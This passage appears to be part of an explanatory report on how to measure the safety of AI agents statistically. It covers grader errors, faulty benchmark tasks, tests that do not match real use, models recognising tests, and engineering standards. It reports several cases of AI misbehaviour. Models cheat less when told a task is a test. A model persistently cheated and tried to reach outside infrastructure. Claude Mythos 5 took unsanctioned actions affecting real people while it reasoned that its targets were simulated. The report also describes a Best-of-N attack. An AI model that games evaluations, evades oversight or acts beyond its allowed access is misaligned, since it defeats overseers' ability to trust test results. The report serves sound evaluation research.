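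A grader's mistakes can also depend on how an agent writes. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a safety grader with human labels on 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused a harmful request and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. This grader would make an agent that explains its refusals look more dangerous than one that refuses without explanation.

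An evaluator who compares two agents can't assume that a grader has the same error rates for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. A grader that guesses has a J of zero. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct the other's score creates a bias proportional to 1/J, so the bias is largest for weak graders. In Fiedler's case study, one such comparison ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

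Fiedler had better results with prediction-powered inference, which starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the grader to reduce random error. In simulations, its intervals had close to 95% coverage. But because the account agent's violations are rare and its grader is imperfect, the method would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%.

Searches for attacks are especially vulnerable to false positives, where a grader marks a safe answer as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that Best-of-N, an attack that tries many versions of a request until one appears to work, disproportionately exploits these errors. If a grader has a 1% false positive rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

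### Scores on the boundary

Some graders give a score instead of a verdict, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold. In research on emergent misalignment, a language model commonly scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and answers with low scores count as misaligned. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) compared two thresholds on the same answers from a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42.00% when a score of exactly 30 also counted.

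The choice of grader mattered too. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences and collected 918 coherent answers. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and the treatment of the boundary. If the answers were independent, sampling error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the usual confidence interval would omit most of the uncertainty.

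Averaging all the scores the grader might give, weighted by their probabilities, reduced the boundary problem. For the legal dataset, this gave 32.71% under either rule. That figure is more stable, but only human labels could establish whether it is more accurate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses two graders from different model families and checks whether its ranking of models changes under 15 combinations of thresholds. A stable ranking supports a comparison between models, but it does not show that any model's misalignment rate is below a limit.

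### Faulty tasks

Even a perfect grader gives wrong results if a task specifies the wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks as faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports, from records of agents attempting the airline tasks, that errors and ambiguities lowered the agents' rate of succeeding in all five attempts by nearly half. Ambiguity lowers this rate especially sharply. An agent that misreads a task one time in five succeeds in all five attempts only 33% of the time.

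*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a typical error in τ²-bench, the account agent's benchmark. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader rejected the answer because the task's designers had set it to look for "1628".

Faulty safety tasks can cause reasonable behaviour to be scored as a violation. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, which tests whether language models deceive people, and found that 27 of its 150 scenarios omitted a necessary fact from at least one version of the prompt. In one, a client asks the model to give the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The prompt omits the fact that the client never made the donation, which is available to the grader, so a model that presents the certificate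 may have no way to tell that it is false.

If 2% of tasks are faulty and record a violation whatever the agent does, no agent can meet a 1% limit on violations. If 2% of tasks can never record a violation, the test misses any danger in those situations. Removing a faulty task after seeing which agents fail it can introduce bias, so evaluators should check the tasks beforehand or apply the same removal rules to tasks that agents pass.

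*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much benchmark quality varies. Its automated audit of 168 benchmarks reported major faults in 77 of the 225 tasks in aider-polyglot, a coding benchmark, but in none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench. The automated auditor is itself a grader, so people still need to check a sample of its findings.

A broken task can also reveal dangerous behaviour. In one UK AISI test of hacking ability, a configuration error had made the task impossible, so the model's failure was not evidence about its ability. But the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure.

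### Tests that do not represent use

Suppose the account agent completes 50,000 conversations with simulated customers and breaks a rule in 50 of them. The observed violation rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.13%. But 5% of real customers say they have lost access to their email, and the agent skips its identity check in 4% of those conversations. No simulated customer says this. The violation rate with real customers is therefore about 0.3%, far above the interval.

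The test alone can't put a useful limit on this error. If it leaves out 5% of real conversations, the rate in use could be anywhere from just under 0.1% to 5.1%, depending on what happens in that 5%. The developer has to find out how common the missing situations are and test them.

Simulators model only part of the world. The navigation agent's simulator may have no wet floors or sensor delays, and a policy can learn to depend on their absence. Scripted users cause a similar problem if they are more patient, truthful or consistent than real customers. Scripted users also make mistakes, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend examining the full conversation to catch errors that the final score doesn't show.

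Hand-picked scenarios distort the measured violation rate because designers choose the dangers they can imagine. A set of difficult requests may produce a rate far above that of ordinary use while missing a common problem nobody thought of. Such a set is useful for finding faults and comparing agents, but to estimate the rate in real use, evaluators must weight the results to match how often each kind of request occurs there, as in importance sampling.

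These biases can also make an agent look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

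### Agents that recognise tests

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can be a separate source of bias. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Other developers' models show a similar trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them at nearly the level of American models.

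Anthropic's own audit gave a lower figure for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit scored the model as aware of a test in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The two measures used different scenarios and methods. The audit used readings from inside the network and counted a transcript only if those readings connected the suspicion to a concrete choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

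If an agent writes that it may be in a test, that does not show that it changed its behaviour as a result, or even that it can tell tests from real use, because it might raise the same suspicion with real customers. A model can also represent a suspicion internally without writing it down, so the absence of any written suspicion does not show that the agent suspects nothing.

Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent suspects it is being tested in 96% of 3,000 test conversations and always obeys the rules when it does. If none of the 3,000 contains a violation, only the other 120 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is then 2.5% rather than 0.1%, and even that assumes the 120 are typical of real use.

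Comparing conversations in which an agent does and does not say it suspects a test is a poor way to measure how suspicion affects behaviour. An extreme scenario may both raise more suspicion and tempt the agent more, so the two groups may differ in more than suspicion. A better experiment gives the agent the same scenario with and without a cue that it is a test. When Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. Telling models the purpose of the test shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. An agent's belief about what a test measures may therefore affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

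The newest models may respond more strongly to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt agents to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and used one scenario and the cue that had looked most revealing in earlier work.

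The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its results, although suppressing those features might also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

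An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation does not excuse bad behaviour either. In a UK AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning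 describes the situation as a simulation.

### Proposed remedies

More realistic scenarios give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. Igor Ivanov, who designed a set of alignment tests called LURE, reports that the tests are indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov argues that a model's suspicion does not harm the evaluation if the model suspects a test equally often in tests and in production. Comparing these rates is the right approach, but a later model may notice differences that the current one misses. Some dangerous situations are also hard to copy convincingly, such as one that gives an agent control over a company's real computers.

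Tests that replay deployment data start from real conversations instead of imitations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations, keeps the opening part of each, and has the new model continue from there. This method addresses missing situations, unrepresentative tests, and models recognising that they are being tested. A random sample of past conversations also has a clear population, so the usual statistical bounds apply to it. However, those conversations were with the old model, and the new one may attract different requests or take a conversation in another direction. Replaying an agent's work also requires a convincing reconstruction of its tools.

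Outside evaluators can rarely use this method because the conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that often only the laboratories that built the models have access to the most informative evidence, and has examined whether public data could replace that evidence.

Monitoring after release observes the population that matters. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents and building tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is direct evidence that tests built from incidents can predict something useful, but OpenAI made other safety changes at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and monitors also miss failures and raise false alarms. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026),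 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Why sample size still matters

A faulty grader or an agent that suspects it is being tested can shift a result by more than the width of its confidence interval. Evaluators still need to calculate how many episodes to run, because they can estimate such a bias only by comparing two measurements, such as a grader's labels with human ones or a test with real use, and both contain random error. Showing that an agent's violation rate is 1% in tests but 2% in use takes about 2,300 episodes from each, the same number needed to distinguish two agents with those rates. With 100 from each, the evaluator would expect one violation in the test and two in use, too few to estimate the bias with any precision.

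Telling an agent that it is in a test can change how often it cheats, and smaller changes take more attempts to detect. When a line saying so was added, cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. An experimenter needs about 31 independent attempts with the line and 31 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. In Fable 5.1, cheating fell from 57% to 53%, which would take about 2,400 of each to detect with the same probability. A small experiment can therefore show that Fable 5.2 responds to the line, but it can't show that Fable 5.1 ignores it.

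## What standards and published evaluations require and report

Some standards in older industries require engineers to show that dangerous failures are rare, with limits as low as one failure in a billion hours, which no practical test could confirm. Rules for AI have so far set no comparable limits on violation rates, and they mostly leave the number of test episodes to the evaluator.

### Failure-rate targets in engineering

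IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends it as a model for AI because it ties both the rigour of development and the target failure probability to the consequences of a failure. For systems in continuous use, the limits are:

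| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, less than | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The last column applies the usual bound for tests without failures to a single machine. For a system that acts only in rare emergencies, the limit is instead set per demand and ranges from one failure in 10 demands at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4. A level 2 shutdown system, with a limit of one in 100, could therefore be tested directly with 299 simulated emergencies.

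IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Manufacturers can measure how often components wear out across thousands of copies, so an engineer can calculate how often the hardware will fail. Software faults are systematic, because every copy of the program fails whenever the same conditions arise. For these faults, the standard prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing, which become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A supplier can also use operating history as evidence if the earlier use was similar and somebody recorded the failures.

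Civil aviation has a stricter limit. A failure that would destroy a large aeroplane may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so system faults caused about one serious accident per ten million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that rate.

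Redundancy is one way to meet such a limit. If three computers each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check the 1,000-hour figure with about 3,000 failure-free hours on each computer. The billion-hour figure is wrong if the computers share a fault, as three copies of the same program do. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, therefore sets requirements for how developers specify, review and test a program, based on how much harm a fault could do, instead of assigning failure rates to software.

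Most of this evidence is unavailable for a neural network, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows and reviewers cannot check its weights against a specification. Developers can still control the design around it. For the account agent, ordinary code could block every account change until the customer has passed an identity check. Engineers can review that code line by line, and it works regardless of what the language model writes. The claim about identity checks would then depend mainly on the code, and the test conversations would be needed only for claims the code does not cover.

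### Binding law and voluntary guidance on AI

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models if these pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The EU's Code of Practice for such models is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not due to a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (the result is similar when someone repeats the test). These criteria rule out many poor tests, but they do not specify whether 50 episodes without unsafe behaviour are enough or whether a test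 needs 5,000.

In the United States, NIST published *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, on 30 January 2026 and accepted public comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft does not appear to be final yet, since NIST's list of announcements in early December 2026 included no final version. Even a final version would probably not be binding by itself, because the responsible centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helps industry develop voluntary standards.

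According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST treats the number of trials per test item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. NIST identifies two sources of variation that add together: randomness in a model's answers and the selection of test items. It also warns that the analysis may leave out other influences, such as prompt format. It advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The separate report by Keller and colleagues covers the statistical models.

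The International Network, whose ten members include the UK's AI Security Institute, the American centre and the European Union, completed its first guidance document in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the document as a step towards a shared approach. The Network recommends running several trials per item, with the number depending on the budget. It also recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items where possible, reporting an interval or standard error, and checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of average accuracy. It notes that a model's answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks its most probable next word, partly because providers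 process requests in batches. One attempt per item is therefore inexact even at this setting.

As a rule of thumb, the Network recommends that evaluators use 70–80% of the test items to tune prompts and settings and reserve 20–30% for the final result. Keeping the two sets separate prevents an evaluator from reporting a result that was tuned to the test. But these proportions suit measurements of what a model can do, where the evaluator has to find the prompts that bring out its best performance. A safety evaluator with little to tune should reserve far more. If a safety test has 200 scenarios, a 20–30% share would leave only 40 to 60 for the final result. If the model committed no violations in them, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 7.2% with 40 scenarios and 4.9% with 60. The Network adds that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentage.

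The document also excludes most behavioural safety tests, since it does not cover tests of agents, deliberate attacks, or propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For agents, the Network refers readers to the NIST draft, an example protocol from METR (a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents), and research papers, including the one by Rabanser and colleagues. Of these, only the NIST draft, which is unfinished, offers official advice on testing an agent like the account agent.

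*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls good reporting necessary for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and correct for the errors of language-model graders.

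| Source | Status | Repetitions per test item |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | No number |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, for companies that sign | No number |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft | Left to the evaluator |
| International Network | Guidance | Several, depending on budget |

### What Princeton researchers asked NIST to add

Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues at Princeton sent NIST two submissions in March 2026, mainly asking it to treat reliability as a separate objective of evaluation alongside capability. Princeton University's comment on the draft argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. Running each task once cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task. Both agents succeed on 70% of attempts, but a developer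 can identify and block the tasks that the first one fails.

The researchers also asked for perturbation tests, reports of the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, and a warning that a single run does not establish reliable performance. They want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating safety. In their own customer-service tests, the final scores alone would not have shown how common incorrect charges and refunds were.

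Some published evaluations use five attempts per task, which is enough to reveal large inconsistencies but not to measure them. Princeton University's response on agent security gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for its approval rate runs from 15% to 95%. An agent that wrongly approves a refund in 10% of attempts would refuse all five times in 59% of tests and look perfectly consistent.

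The same response suggests that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure will probably need to be reliable in 99.9% to 99.999% of cases and says that no current agent comes close. Demonstrating that level of reliability by testing would take between 2,995 and 299,572 independent episodes without a failure. Five attempts at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, one of the group's two benchmarks, make 825 episodes, which is too few for the lower figure even if they were all independent. The proposed protocol would show that many agents are unreliable, but an agent that passed it would still need a much larger test before anyone could trust it in critical infrastructure.

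The researchers want the pass mark to depend on the use, so that a chatbot that handles payments has to meet a higher standard than an internal research assistant. They also want the standard to be higher when no person reviews the agent's actions, and they recommend regular retesting because providers update models frequently.

### What published evaluations report

Many evaluations still fall short of the voluntary guidance. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues write that many agent benchmarks report a single run per agent, with no confidence interval or standard error, and that some average three runs but still give no interval. Their example is the original GAIA paper, which reported single-run accuracy without discussing how much it would vary. They do not measure how common these practices are. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* similarly describes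 the adoption of existing statistical methods as uneven.

Software may be part of the reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* finds that almost none of the tools for small evaluations quantify uncertainty, and many rely on language-model graders. According to the paper, the most dangerous choice is to run significance tests on the graders' raw scores, because the p-values look rigorous but ignore the graders' errors.

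Following published advice on better practice can still produce intervals that are too narrow. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA. On the 26 hardest questions, it answered correctly in 44.2% of attempts, and the intraclass correlation (the share of variance due to differences between questions) was 0.629. The paper's formula for the standard error treats all 1,664 attempts as independent, which gives a margin of ±2.4 percentage points. For a claim about similar questions, the margin should also reflect the small sample of 26 questions, which widens it to about ±16 points.

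Safety evaluations published in 2026 differ widely in how much evidence they contain. The last column of the table below gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate that each design would support if no violations occurred. This bound assumes that the tested situations are a random sample of those the claim covers.

| Evaluation | Independent observations | Episodes or items per agent | Training runs | Bound from a clean result |
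|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, airline customer service | 26 tasks | 130 | 1 per model | 10.9% |
| Shang and colleagues, agents with tools | 157 recordings | 1,249 | 1 per model | 1.9% |
| UK AISI, hacking exercise | 43 attempts at one exercise | 43 | 1 | 6.7%, for this exercise only |
| Yun and colleagues, simulated drone | 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 10 per method | 0.3% for one agent |

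None of the three language-model tests could support a limit of 1%, however well the model behaved. The number of episodes is a poor guide to a test's strength. Shang and colleagues used almost ten times as many test items as Rabanser and colleagues, but only six times as many independent situations.

In the UK AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 10% to 36%. Even 10% is alarming, so a developer doesn't need more attempts to conclude that the model is unsafe in this exercise.

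Yun and colleagues report a result of zero violations for PS2-RL, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate of each of the ten agents separately. For the average rate across all agents the method might produce, treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give an upper bound of 0.03%, but the ten training runs alone support a bound of only 26%. The method's safety proof is stronger evidence than these tests. Claims about aircraft software similarly rely on the design to support a limit that testing could not.

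The language-model studies provide little evidence about training methods. Even Golechha and colleagues' comparison of training prompts used only two seeds. If both runs had produced well-behaved agents, up to 78% of such runs could still produce badly behaved ones, at 95% confidence.

Graders also differ in how far readers can check them. The simulator in the drone study measures height directly. UK AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples identified by people, in line with the Network's guidance. The language model that Rabanser and colleagues used as a grader has to quote the passage of the transcript that shows a violation, so a reader with the transcripts can quickly reject false alarms. Finding violations that the grader missed requires people to read a sample of the conversations it passed.

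### Fixed minimum numbers of runs

A standard could require a minimum number of attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues come closest to proposing such a minimum. They write that five or more attempts per question make estimates considerably more stable, and that the intraclass correlation settles by 8 to 16 attempts for structured tasks and 32 or more for complex reasoning. With two attempts, they would have estimated GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest GAIA questions at 0.43, compared with 0.30 after 64.

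The main argument for a common minimum number of test runs is that it would make results easier to compare. Princeton University asks NIST to develop standard protocols with repeated runs so that people can compare systems with each other and over time. A minimum would also make it harder for a developer to stop testing while the results look good. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of completing 20 independent episodes without a violation, but only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 without one.

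Preregistration offers some of the same protection without setting one number for every test. The International Network considers it best practice for evaluators to write down their experiments and have them approved before they gain access to the model. But a developer could still preregister a test that is too small, so anyone who relies on the result has to check that the plan can support the claim.

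*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating software-engineering tools built on language models, recommends basing the number of runs on the precision the evaluator needs and the cost of achieving it, rather than on an arbitrary rule such as always running a benchmark 100 times. The Network likewise lets the budget determine the number of runs, and calls it an open question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation can count as good practice.

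Cost is a strong argument against many repeated attempts at the same tasks. On GAIA's hardest questions, going from five attempts to 32 would multiply GPT-5's test cost by more than six but reduce the standard error for similar questions by less than 5%. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, dividing 400 attempts among 100 questions gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among ten. A minimum number of attempts per question could therefore make a safety test worse if evaluators met it by using fewer questions. Mustahsan and colleagues' figure of 32 attempts applies to measuring an agent's consistency, which requires repeats.

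Choosing the number of episodes by the precision of the estimate can also go wrong when violations are rare. If the first few episodes contain no violations, a Wald or bootstrap interval has zero width and so meets any precision target. A rule based on precision therefore needs an exact bound, or an anytime-valid one if the evaluator checks the results during the test.

The best reason not to set one minimum for every safety test is that the stakes differ. If a standard required 100 independent episodes, a test with no violations would put the violation rate below 3%. That might be acceptable for an agent whose worst failure is a delayed refund, but it would be almost useless for one that can delete the customer database. The developers of both agents could still truthfully advertise that they had met the standard.

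A standard for AI agents could follow IEC 61508 and set the maximum violation rate according to the harm, along with a confidence level. Together, these would determine the number of test episodes needed. At 95% confidence, a limit of one leaked address per 1,000 conversations would require 2,995 conversations without a leak. A limit of one deleted database per million episodes would require about three million without a deletion, so a developer would probably have to remove the agent's permission to delete databases rather than test it.
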